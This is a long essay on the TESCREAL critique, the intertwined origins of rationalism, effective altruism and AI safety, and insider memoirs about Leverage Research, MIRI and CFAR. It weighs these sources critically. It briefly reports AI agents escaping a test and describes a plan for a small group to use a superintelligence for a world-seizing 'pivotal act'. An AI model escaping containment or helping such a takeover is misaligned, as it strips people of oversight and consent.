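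Gebru and Torres call this period the first wave of eugenics. It relied on selective breeding, which needed many generations to have any effect. The second wave began when genetic engineering and other new technologies made it possible, at least in theory, to alter people within one generation. Its supporters said individuals would choose the changes for themselves, an approach philosophers often call "liberal eugenics". According to Gebru and Torres, the Extropians were the first organised movement of the second wave, and the other ideologies grew out of it or joined it.

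In this account, AGI is the latest version of the eugenics project. Gebru told Torres that she had expected to find a vague resemblance between AGI and eugenics, and was surprised and saddened to find a direct link. She learned from the first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007, that he wanted "transhuman AGI". In her view, he wanted to create beings that would not be human at all.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, says Gebru and Torres based their conclusions on the writings of leading figures, reporters' investigations of projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They identified four things the seven ideologies share: common roots and overlapping membership, a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry.

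The last part of Gebru and Torres's argument concerns present harm. Engineers normally test a product against its intended job, but a system meant to do everything has no defined job, so nobody can say what a proper test would be. Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for badly paid workers and unsafe products. They recommend building smaller systems with clear purposes, a recommendation that doesn't depend on tracing the history back to Galton.

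### Are they the same people?

In a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compares the seven movements to towns that have spread until nobody can see the borders between them. The comparison works well for the best-known people. Bostrom was on the Extropians' list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped create longtermism. Yudkowsky was an Extropian and a Singularitarian before he became a rationalist.

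The article gives two definitions of a "TESCREAList", however, and they have very different consequences. The first is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and the second is anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven. Most of seven means at least four. Since

4 + 4 = 8 > 7

any two people who fit the first definition must share at least one ideology. The second definition requires only two, and seven ideologies can make 21 different pairs. A transhumanist who is also a cosmist would qualify, and so would an effective altruist who is also a longtermist, although the two might have no belief in common. The word "linked" is also much weaker than "endorses", because donors, employees and friends are all linked to something.

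Some of the people being described made a similar complaint. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although he was supposedly great friends with them. Gebru said she had not known what cosmism was until she worked on the paper. Goertzel is the only person Globaia's digest lists under cosmism. He left the Singularity Institute in 2010, the year he published his cosmist manifesto, after years of disagreeing with Yudkowsky about whether to build AI.

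The funding claims need the same care. Globaia lists more than $1.6 million from Thiel to the Singularity Institute in an entry for its founding in 2000. The total is about right, but Thiel began giving large sums only years later. Another entry lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, although according to the accompanying text the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI. These may be errors in the digest rather than the paper, but the second shows how easily a chart of connections can make a personal connection look like funding.

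The overlap includes a few dozen prominent people, many of them very influential. But neither Karnofsky nor Hassenfeld came to charity through transhumanism, and Singer published his argument 16 years before the Extropy Institute was founded.

### Did one idea descend from another?

Good evidence supports some of these connections. Huxley was both a eugenicist and a transhumanist, and historians had connected transhumanism with British and American eugenics well before Gebru and Torres did. Yudkowsky took the idea of the Singularity from the Extropians' circle and taught rationality partly to find people who could help with AI. Longtermism also owes a good deal to transhumanism, because when Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, he counted it as a catastrophe if humanity never developed into something beyond human.

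The link between rationalism and effective altruism is much weaker. In the Truthdig article, Torres suggests that effective altruism is what happens when rationalists turn to ethics. But Ord decided to start his organisation three years before LessWrong existed, and GiveWell's founders were trying to decide where to donate their own money. A few rationalists had turned to ethics as Torres describes, including Anand, who created the "EffectiveAltruism" page on the SL4 wiki in 2003. But Anand did not start the organisations that made the name popular.

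Torres also credits longtermists with pioneering AI safety. Yudkowsky was writing about Friendly AI in 2001, and nobody used the word "longtermism" until 2017, but Torres reasonably answers that people held the view before it had a name. Bostrom held it in 2003, but Yudkowsky's first reason for caution, that Brian Atkins would probably prefer to stay alive, didn't depend on longtermism.

In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru conceded that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists do not have to be transhumanists. She thought the wish to maximise some kind of value united all seven TESCREAL movements. Torres agreed that this way of thinking had been very influential, but pointed out that nobody has to be a utilitarian to be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist.

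In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres, the blogger Ozy Brennan offers a better account of what these people share. The reply appeared in Asterisk, the magazine funded by Open Philanthropy. Brennan compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, who put the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will largely determine it, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both sides believed in elections.

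Brennan objected that Torres treats shared assumptions as a single creed. An effective altruist may accept the argument about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a left-leaning transhumanist institute, objected more strongly that the acronym groups together philosophies with mutually exclusive principles, and called it a conspiracy theory. The philosopher Seth Lazar thought it was highly polemical and said it ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that "polemical" is in the eye of the beholder.

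Lazar's point matters most for a claim Torres made in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast in which Hendrix (2024) interviewed Torres and several other scholars. Torres said that the profit motive explains half or less of what the leading AI companies do, and that without these ideologies we "almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". Shane Legg fits this claim well, since a book by Kurzweil convinced him that AGI was coming and he had worked for Goertzel. Demis Hassabis fits it less well, since he spent a year getting into a Singularity Summit mainly to meet Thiel.

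The ambition is also older than the Extropians. Globaia includes the 1955 proposal that launched AI as a field, which aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities". The ideologies can help explain why DeepMind began in 2010 and why a particular investor funded it, but they do much less to explain why Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid against one another for Hinton's team in 2012, which they did for commercial reasons.

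### What follows about guilt?

Gebru and Torres claim that these movements have eugenicists among their ancestors. The summary on DAIR's page for *The TESCREAL Bundle* also states that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and links them to the attitudes of earlier eugenicists.

A movement's origins alone can't establish this. Many respectable fields have ugly beginnings, including much of statistics, which Galton also helped to found. The word "eugenics" makes the problem worse because it covers very different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) explains that its literal meaning, "good birth", describes something all prospective parents might want, while its history ties it to forced sterilisation and Nazi mass murder. A parent can want a healthy child without endorsing California's policy. Torres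 replies that a liberal programme would become coercive in practice, which is a serious prediction that needs its own evidence.

The better evidence is what people in these movements have said and done. Bostrom's 1996 email was racist. Torres reports that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. In 2023 Carla Cremer, the former member of Bostrom's institute, described a scoring system that leaders of effective altruism had tested on members. She said members lost points for an IQ below 120 and could also lose them for working on global poverty or climate change. These are serious facts about the people concerned, and the scoring system reflects badly on whoever approved it.

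Some of Torres's other evidence is weaker. Torres quotes a passage in which Bostrom worried that less intelligent people might have more children, until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". Bostrom listed this as an existential risk in 2002, but he also wrote that evolution works too slowly for it to matter before other technologies made the question irrelevant. Torres also mentions a book from the 1980s in which Singer defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Many disabled people find that view abhorrent, but Singer reached it through his own moral philosophy, so effective altruism can't have inherited it from the Extropians.

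We can't tell from a list of shocking statements how common the attitudes are. Torres said that they appear everywhere once you start looking for them, but anyone who looks for bad examples will find them in any movement that has published millions of words. About half of the movement's funding goes to global health, mostly for people in poor countries. That doesn't excuse anyone's racism, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that eugenic contempt drives the whole bundle.

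Torres makes a further charge, that belief in an enormous future could lead people to justify terrible acts. The worry comes from arithmetic like Bostrom's. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives, and that someone can reduce the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

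In the sentence Torres quotes, Bostrom puts the gain at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too low. The eight billion people now alive count for almost nothing next to either that figure or the corrected one.

Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements treat such results as paradoxes to solve rather than instructions to follow. Members call the point where they stop following an argument "getting off the crazy train". Brennan also says that people who worry about AI think it is coming soon and is likely to be dangerous, so their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In 2014, Karnofsky had learned much the same about the leading people at MIRI and Bostrom's institute.

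But some members did argue from tiny probabilities. In the 2023 Truthdig conversation, Gebru recalled that more than ten years earlier, someone had told her about an effective altruism conference with Thiel as its keynote speaker. The person said that even the smallest chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important problem, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru's account is second-hand and the date is her own estimate, but it fits the 2013 Summit, where Thiel spoke.

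The disagreement between Torres and longtermists is partly about philosophy, although Brennan claims that it is really about facts and "philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Almost any moral theory will treat AI as urgent if it will probably kill everyone within 30 years. But if the chance is one in a million, whether to spend large sums on it depends heavily on how much future people count. The danger Torres describes is therefore a real feature of the argument for acting on such small chances, but there is much less evidence that many members act on that argument.

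### Two lineages that met

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, gave a simpler account in 2026. He wrote that the rationalists descend from the Extropians, and that effective altruism is a separate movement that joined the discussion of AI after the basic ideas were in place. He called the intellectual history "a story for another day" and gave no sources for it. Smith has lived on and off in the Bay Area for a quarter century but describes himself as a "quasi-outsider" who has spent only a little time among effective altruists.

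The documents support Smith's outline. The Extropians' list led to SL4 and then to LessWrong, and many of the same people moved from one to the next. Giving What We Can's first pledge was only about poverty, and by the time it launched, Yudkowsky and Hanson had already finished their debate about runaway AI. Smith also writes that the group that mattered to people in technology in San Francisco in the 2000s was the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for freedom on the internet, and not LessWrong, as many of the books suggest.

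His tree makes the two groups look more separate than they were, though. People moved between them while both were still forming. Ord believes he heard about existential risk from Bostrom on the day they met in 2003. Bostrom's institute later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. LessWrong held a contest on efficient charity in 2010, before effective altruism had its name.

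Smith also thinks effective altruism has probably influenced the discussion of AI safety much less than people believe. That may be true of the field's ideas, but not of its funding. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the ideas to Yudkowsky and much of the funding to effective altruists, who dominate the field partly because they took up the problem early. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

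### How Ahmed and her colleagues studied the field

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied how the beliefs spread instead of where they came from. She published the study in 2024 with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, in the same special issue of the journal First Monday as Gebru and Torres's paper.

Ahmed had met people with these views at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley, and noticed that they were close-knit and had little mainstream influence. She told Hendrix that the project began in 2022 because Bankman-Fried was about to give the group a lot of money. She asked her colleagues why the study would still matter if the community dissolved a year later. They thought it would at least help explain how excitement about AI makes people accept certain beliefs. Bankman-Fried's fund did collapse, but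 the community grew.

The study describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues examined four of its activities. Online forums and career advisers bring people in and suggest what they should work on. Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive, which makes the problem seem urgent. Researchers turn concerns about AI into technical questions, and prize competitions pay newcomers to answer them. The study opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and only later realises how far one community has influenced these choices.

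They concluded that the activities reinforce one another, and that members keep influencing public debate because they now work in companies, universities and government. People can help spread the beliefs without sharing them. Ahmed noticed that some computer science professors used money from Bankman-Fried's fund to take a term off teaching, and treated it as an ordinary grant without asking what the funder hoped to achieve. Others wore the movement's merchandise and told her they did not agree with all of its ideas but really liked the community.

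Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, described the process to Hendrix as a funnel and said that organisations in the movement were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Gleiberman had found that the Centre for Effective Altruism used the same word for its own recruitment.

The study is more cautious than the TESCREAL argument, which traces a single line of descent from Galton. It says that several overlapping communities "merged", which is closer to Anthis's account of four groups converging. Its explanation of how a belief spreads does not settle whether the belief is true, since climate scientists also have careers advice, forecasts and prizes. A comparison with a field like climate science would show which of these practices are unusual.

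The review process was also unusual. Jenna Burrell, the other editor, said that she had gathered papers about power that had struggled to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Burrell and Metcalf thought earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of the industry itself. They may have been right, but contributors who already agreed about the industry were less likely to catch each other's overstatements.

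Transformer has the opposite financial interest but found much the same thing. Its reporter described researchers who live with, date and work with one another, and publish on LessWrong rather than in journals. Naomi Saphra of Harvard recalled that academics were at first suspicious of the field, as you would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The reporter also gave the researchers' reasons for working this way, including that journals are slow and that many researchers expect superintelligence within a decade.

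### The beginning becomes political

By the autumn of 2026, Trump's allies had circulated a memo that put Dario Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism, according to an Axios report that Noahpinion quotes. The memo described the movement as fringe and cultish, and linked it with abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds.

Amodei was an early member but not a founder. He took Ord's pledge the year after the launch, when GiveWell was already three years old. He also wasn't warning of AI catastrophe early on, as his doubts in the 2011 call with Tallinn show. The memo's version is useful because it gives the movement a single founder who runs a company in conflict with the government.

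The activist who writes as DataRepublican worked backwards from a more recent event. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI that was viewed more than 170 million times. Right-wing users of the social network X suspected a campaign and began tracing the money behind groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They kept finding effective altruists, and DataRepublican then mapped the network.

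Effective altruists supply so much of the money behind AI safety that anyone who traces the funding will find them. That search can't show what share of effective altruists work on AI, because it misses those who only fund malaria nets. DataRepublican also claims that members can justify almost anything just by showing that the chance of extinction "isn't zero". Torres, who comes from the opposite end of politics, makes a similar charge, and what Karnofsky learned in 2014 counts against both.

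The Stanford Review went further and alleged that effective altruists had planned the whole campaign for a slowdown. Its account starts on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped from a test. To show who belongs to the network, it lists people's employers and donors, the years they opened EA Forum accounts, whom they married and, in one case, whom they used to date.

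Some of this is good evidence of membership. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, founded a student effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015. A forum account is much weaker evidence, because critics of the movement can open one too. The Review also reports that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on an account less than a week old. The timing makes it very likely that Coxon and the newspaper had agreed on when to publish, as people with news to announce often do, but it doesn't show that anyone else had planned the earlier events.

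Sociologists also map networks, but they can decide what to include before they know what they will find. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a 2026 conference, maps co-authorship in a chosen set of AI safety publications. It finds that researchers with experience in both universities and companies connect the two. Co-authorship shows that people worked together, whereas a shared donor or an old relationship does not.

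The choice of whom to include can also be political. The left-leaning New Republic prominently describes Thiel as a patron of the movement and an associate of Yudkowsky. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Thiel helped found in 1987, traces funding from Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried but does not mention Thiel.

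## What do critics from inside remember differently?

In October 2021, two women who had worked for Bay Area organisations in this history published memoirs within a week of each other. Zoe Curzi wrote about Leverage Research, the main organiser of the first EA Summit, and Jessica Taylor wrote about MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Together, the memoirs mostly cover 2015 to 2019. Both women can describe first-hand what it was like to work for the founders, but they know about the founding only from other people.

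### Leverage and the early movement

Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011 as a small community that studied psychology, compared causes and tried projects to improve the world. Its members worked with Connection Theory, Anders's own theory of the mind. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, welcomed the group on LessWrong because it shared his interest in existential risk and rationality training. He also warned its members that readers would doubt the theory and their research methods.

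In 2012 Anthis and Mark Lee of Leverage set up a network of student groups, which they eventually called The High Impact Network (THINK). Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours already had student groups, but Anthis says this was the first network for the movement as a whole. It faded within a couple of years as the groups became more independent. Lee and Anders had also backed the name "effective altruism" when MacAskill doubted it. Leverage was therefore close to the centre of the movement as it took shape.

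The group had little money for its size. It spent about $2 million between 2012 and 2016, and a related institute spent another $310,000. Together they spent roughly $466,000 a year. In its first seven and a half years, the group used just over 100 person-years of work, or about 13 people at a time. That comes to around $35,000 a year per person, including rent and every other cost. This figure is rough because the two periods don't match exactly, but people living on so little in the Bay Area depend heavily on whoever houses and employs them.

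### What Curzi described

Within a few months of joining Leverage, Curzi heard from a supervisor that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) quotes this and several other passages from Curzi's account. According to Curzi, Leverage's trainers did intimate psychological work with people they lived with, or whose funding they helped to decide. Senior members examined the minds of junior members, but not the other way round. The plan for saving the world required a team of young people to turn themselves into Elon Musks.

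Some members of Leverage came to fear that others had planted harmful mental processes in them, and they talked about these as demons. People who left signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the group. Curzi wrote that Leverage had been very good at convincing her that her feelings didn't matter, and that she needed years to trust her own judgement again.

Others who had been there remembered it differently. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, which appeared anonymously shortly before Curzi's memoir, set out basic facts about the group and was written because Anders was seeking money for new work. One former member thought such lists of facts read like gossip, and said that Leverage had harmed them in some ways but had been good for them overall. They later added that others had much worse experiences, and that their own might have been unusual because they had been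 building an outside company and had friends elsewhere. This addition makes Curzi's account more believable, because it suggests why two honest people could remember the same group so differently.

By the time Curzi wrote, Anders had ended the original group, and most of its members had left. On 23 October he discussed it with Anna Salamon of CFAR, and the LessWrong thread *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* links to a transcript. In April 2022, Leverage published a report on its own inquiry into former members' experiences. An organisation investigating itself can reach people who would never talk to a journalist, but former members may be less frank with it.

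Oliver Habryka, who had interned at Leverage, later made the more serious allegation that Leverage had placed spies in other organisations and tried to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some effective altruists blamed the Centre for lending Leverage respectability. In August 2018, during the period Curzi wrote about, three of the Centre's staff attended another EA Summit, which Leverage's sister organisation had helped to create, and one gave the keynote.

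### Taylor's two years at MIRI

Taylor had a job offer from Google in 2015 but took a lower-paid job at MIRI because she thought AI safety was more important. At first she enjoyed it very much. She worked on logical induction, the research that later helped MIRI win a large grant from Open Philanthropy, and made many lasting friends.

The mood changed in 2017. At a conference early that year, another guest remarked that a "short timelines bug" was going around, because a prominent researcher was persuading people that AI would match human beings within 5 to 15 years. MIRI then became very secretive. Taylor and her colleagues were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, since anybody with a secret project would have to reveal that they had one. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating when such AI would arrive, people discouraged her on the grounds that an honest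 public discussion would make it come sooner. Someone in the community told her that if she expected a longer wait, she must think she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. (Taylor later added a note that Yudkowsky himself would strongly reject this argument.)

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break after taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep problems at once. She believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. In her memoir she asks whether this is surprising, given that people had encouraged her for over a year to believe a blog post could help destroy the world.

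Her account of the secrecy is first-hand, but its link to her illness is an inference. The secrecy helps explain her fears, but not why she fell ill when most of her colleagues, who heard the same warnings, did not. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle who had gone into psychiatric hospitals, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She admitted it was hard to hold the organisations responsible for people who had only attended their events or moved in the same circle.

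Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered. He said another commenter's recollections more or less matched his own. He was reluctant to say much, in case others concluded that they couldn't criticise an employer without the employer arguing back.

Several people asked for corrections, and Taylor added them to her text. An instructor at CFAR had agreed with her that the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk. Salamon, who had headed CFAR, said this was some people's plan, but staff usually accepted people as they were. Taylor also described a rumour that had frightened her. Police had arrested masked protesters at a CFAR event in 2019, and she first heard that somebody close to CFAR had told the police the protesters had a gun. By the time she wrote, she knew that the people who ran the campsite had reported the gun.

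Many readers rejected her suggestion that Leverage had handled strange beliefs better than the circle around MIRI and CFAR. One had worked for both MIRI and CFAR without enjoying either very much, and was close to someone who had worked at both CFAR and Leverage. This reader was confident that Leverage had done more widespread harm, of a different kind, since at least mid-2017.

Former staff also disagreed about CFAR. One, writing under a pseudonym, described employees who felt cut off from society and looked down on outsiders as "normies". A former colleague replied that this did not match their experience at all, since their friendships outside the community had grown while they worked there. The colleague guessed that the two had worked there at different times or moved in different circles, and did not accuse the writer of lying.

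### Scott Alexander's answer

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander offered a different explanation. He wrote that Taylor had belonged to a group around Michael Vassar, the former president of the Singularity Institute, and that she had left this out. According to Alexander, Vassar taught that ordinary society, including MIRI and CFAR, was hopelessly corrupt, and tried to free people from it with long conversations and sometimes drugs. Alexander alleged that this had driven several people to psychosis, and that members of the group discouraged them from seeking treatment. He said he didn't think Vassar did it on purpose, and admitted he did not have hard evidence for all his points.

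His comment changed how people received the memoir. In December, Taylor reported in *Occupational Infohazards* that her post had scored more than 200 votes before he replied and had since fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. The votes show that readers tended to believe him, but most of them had no independent knowledge of what had happened.

Alexander later spoke to Vassar, who disagreed with him, and added an update to his comment. They agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community. Vassar had influenced some of the people in it, but he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread, and Vassar still denied it. In the comment, Alexander also quoted a long passage from the blog of a hostile former member known as Ziz. One person named in the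 discussion returned to the site to correct a false statement about their life.

Taylor answered Alexander that if people can't affect one another's minds very strongly, the charge against Vassar has no merit, and if they can, Leverage's worries about mental influence were less silly than everyone thought. Alexander conceded that he was being somewhat inconsistent, but said he preferred that to settling on a tidy answer too early. Another commenter suggested that the inconsistency could be resolved if a very small number of people were unusually good at influencing others. Taylor replied that someone should then find out how they do it.

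Both explanations could be true, since a person could be under great strain at work and also have friends who made things worse. The pseudonymous writer on CFAR claimed that at least four people who had worked with MIRI or CFAR had psychotic episodes without having listened to Vassar's ideas about corruption. If true, this would count heavily against Alexander's version, but another person who knew the organisation well had no idea who the four could be.

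### Vassar's own recollections

Vassar gave his own views in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and has known him for almost twenty years. Vassar still worries about AI and puts the chance of disaster by 2027 at a single-digit percentage, which he considers high enough to be concerning. But he called the people who campaign for a pause in AI development "bad people", and said that nobody who calls for international cooperation on AI believes it will make humanity more likely to survive. Vassar used to run the Singularity Institute, but that gives him no special knowledge of what these campaigners privately believe. Shapira, who volunteers for one of their groups, told Vassar to say it to his face, and Vassar did.

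Vassar gave a more useful account in October 2025, when he and Taylor met the New York Times reporter Cade Metz. Zack Davis, who has been around the community since 2008 and now often criticises it, published a transcript. Vassar recalled that in 2008 nobody used the term "rationalist community" or expected a movement to grow from the bottom up. He and his friends assumed that powerful people wanted to know the truth but were bad at finding it, so it would help to show them how to reason and why the stakes were high. He believes the community stopped thinking once it became respectable.

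He also told Metz that everybody's goal had always been to get people to consider some simple arguments that AI could destroy humanity. But records show that when Vassar became the institute's president in 2009, it still gave its purpose as developing a safe general AI itself. He may be remembering the part of the work he cared about most, or the part that still looks good.

In its early days, LessWrong banned discussion of existential risk for a time. In the same conversation, Taylor said she thought the ban was a clever strategy, because it made Yudkowsky look less as if he was promoting his own views, and he expected people who learned to think better to come to agree with him about AI anyway. She did not join MIRI until 2015, so she was guessing at his motives, but her guess fits his 2003 message about using a book on rationality to attract programmers.

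### Elmore on the plan to remake the world

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, one of the groups that Vassar condemns. She came to AI risk through effective altruism and the rationalist community, and later moved from San Francisco to Washington to work with elected politicians. She told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that the chance of disaster was probably 50 to 60%. She shares the founders' fear but objects to their belief that a few technical people should decide what to do about it.

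In a second interview in autumn 2026, she told Shapira that Yudkowsky had planned a coup. He wanted his own team to build a superintelligence and then carry out a "pivotal act", meaning an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. She said he had never asked himself whether it was acceptable to "usurp the entire world".

Shapira and Elmore argued about Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", in which a superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act where those wishes agreed. Shapira thought this already took people's consent into account, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced. Elmore saw no sign that he would have. The central question is whether predicting what people would agree to can replace asking them. Shapira's answer also requires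 the machine to predict correctly, which nobody could check until someone had built it.

Elmore did not work with Yudkowsky in those years and relies on documents for this subject, but they give her a good deal of support. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 involved acting in secret and resisting or evading government regulation. Taylor provides some later first-hand evidence. She remembers Soares often talking about the need for a plan to make the whole future go well, and one example involved a small group taking over the world with the help of a limited AI. Soares replied that this was only an illustration and that the group did not have to be MIRI.

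Yudkowsky's first doubt, in 2000, was about people who might not want to die for his project, so the claim that he never considered what right he had to build the machine goes too far. But when he later wrote about his mistakes, he said much more about the machine's goals than about that question.

Elmore also has a personal quarrel with him. She told Shapira that a photograph he had posed for made it harder for her to speak about AI safety in public, and that she felt betrayed. Anyone can read the plan of 2000 for themselves, but her anger is a reason for caution about how she describes his character.

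### Allegations of sexual misconduct

Time's February 2023 investigation reported that seven women alleged misconduct in and around effective altruism, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Some thought the community's way of life made it worse, because its members often shared houses, workplaces and partners. One woman said that a man with influence over jobs arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, had her stay in his home and made a crude sexual remark to her. Later that month, a board member of the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism said he was the man. He apologised and resigned.

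Both sides confirmed that case. Most of the others rest on the women's accounts and what the reporter could check. In March 2023 Bloomberg reported that five women said men in the community around AI safety and rationalism had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Women who had complained to the police or to the community's mediators said others had treated them as troublemakers while protecting the men.

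The Centre's community health team, which handles such complaints, responded that it already knew about some of the cases Time reported and had barred people from its events. This shows that complaints sometimes had consequences, and that some organisers knew about problems that ordinary members and readers of the movement's histories did not.

Neither article can show whether misconduct was more common in these circles than in other places where young people live and work together. That would require surveying a representative sample of current and former members. But the allegations do change how one reads the friendly memoirs, which describe group houses and long private conversations mainly as ways good ideas spread.

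### Pay, secrecy and fear

Friendly accounts usually mention low pay as a sign of dedication, while the critics describe the dependence that came with it, especially where an employer was also a landlord or a therapist. Taylor writes that people at MIRI and CFAR spent much of their free time "debugging" one another, which meant looking for the mental habits that held someone back. Salamon did a lot of this while she headed CFAR. Taylor heard that debugging sessions at CFAR sometimes became mixed up with disputes over who should leave, though she did not claim to have seen this herself.

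Status depended partly on how people regarded Yudkowsky. Taylor recalls Salamon complaining that Vassar was making a colleague "downvote Eliezer in his head", which would leave the community without an agreed leader. Years later, Salamon said she had been worried about bias, because Vassar encouraged people only to lower their opinion of Yudkowsky, never to raise it. In 2021 Taylor wrote that several people had told her the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. In 2025 she attributed the remark to either Salamon or Soares, but could not remember which. Her testimony is good evidence of the general attitude, but it would be unfair to attribute the exact words to either of them.

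The secrecy also limits what historians can know. Yudkowsky had argued in public since the 1990s, and most of his mistakes are still online. But if MIRI's researchers could not ask one another about their work in 2017, outsiders will probably never learn much about it.

The friendly memoirs also describe fear of the end of the world, but mostly as a reason to act. Worley, for example, mainly remembers arguing online about dangerous AI. The same fear seems to have been much harder to live with for Taylor, who worked on the problem all day, spent most of her social life with people who did the same, and came to feel that solving it was uniquely her job.

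The critics also mention people whom the founding story tends to omit. Leverage is the clearest example, because effective altruists now have little reason to publicize their connection to it, although Anthis does so without embarrassment.

### Who writes, and who stays silent

Suppose that 100 people have worked at an organisation and ten of them had a terrible time. If three of those ten write about it and only two of the other 90 do, readers will find three unhappy memoirs and two happy ones, even though 90 of the 100 were fine. If none of the ten writes because they are afraid of losing friends or grants, readers will find only praise. Memoirs can therefore be good evidence that something happened, but are very poor evidence of how often it did.

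Both kinds of silence affected this history. Taylor kept quiet for about four years, largely out of fear, and spoke only after LessWrong readers had responded well to Curzi's memoir. A critic who had posted about Leverage anonymously began to comment more openly in 2021, and immediately received an email saying that Anders had already guessed who they were. Private criticism written at the time, like Cotton-Barratt's letter to Bostrom, is less distorted by hindsight, but outsiders seldom see it.

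The people who defended MIRI and CFAR were not a representative sample either. Some had worked there or had close friends who did, and happy employees with no interest in arguing online had little reason to join in.

The two memoirs of October 2021 are also less independent than they look. Taylor organised hers around Curzi's, point by point, and said that having another account in front of her helped her remember. This probably brought back real events she would otherwise have left out. It also encouraged her to notice whatever resembled Leverage, so the similarities between the memoirs are weaker evidence than if the women had written separately. Nobody has collected the memories of the students who ran a THINK group for a year, then graduated and moved on.
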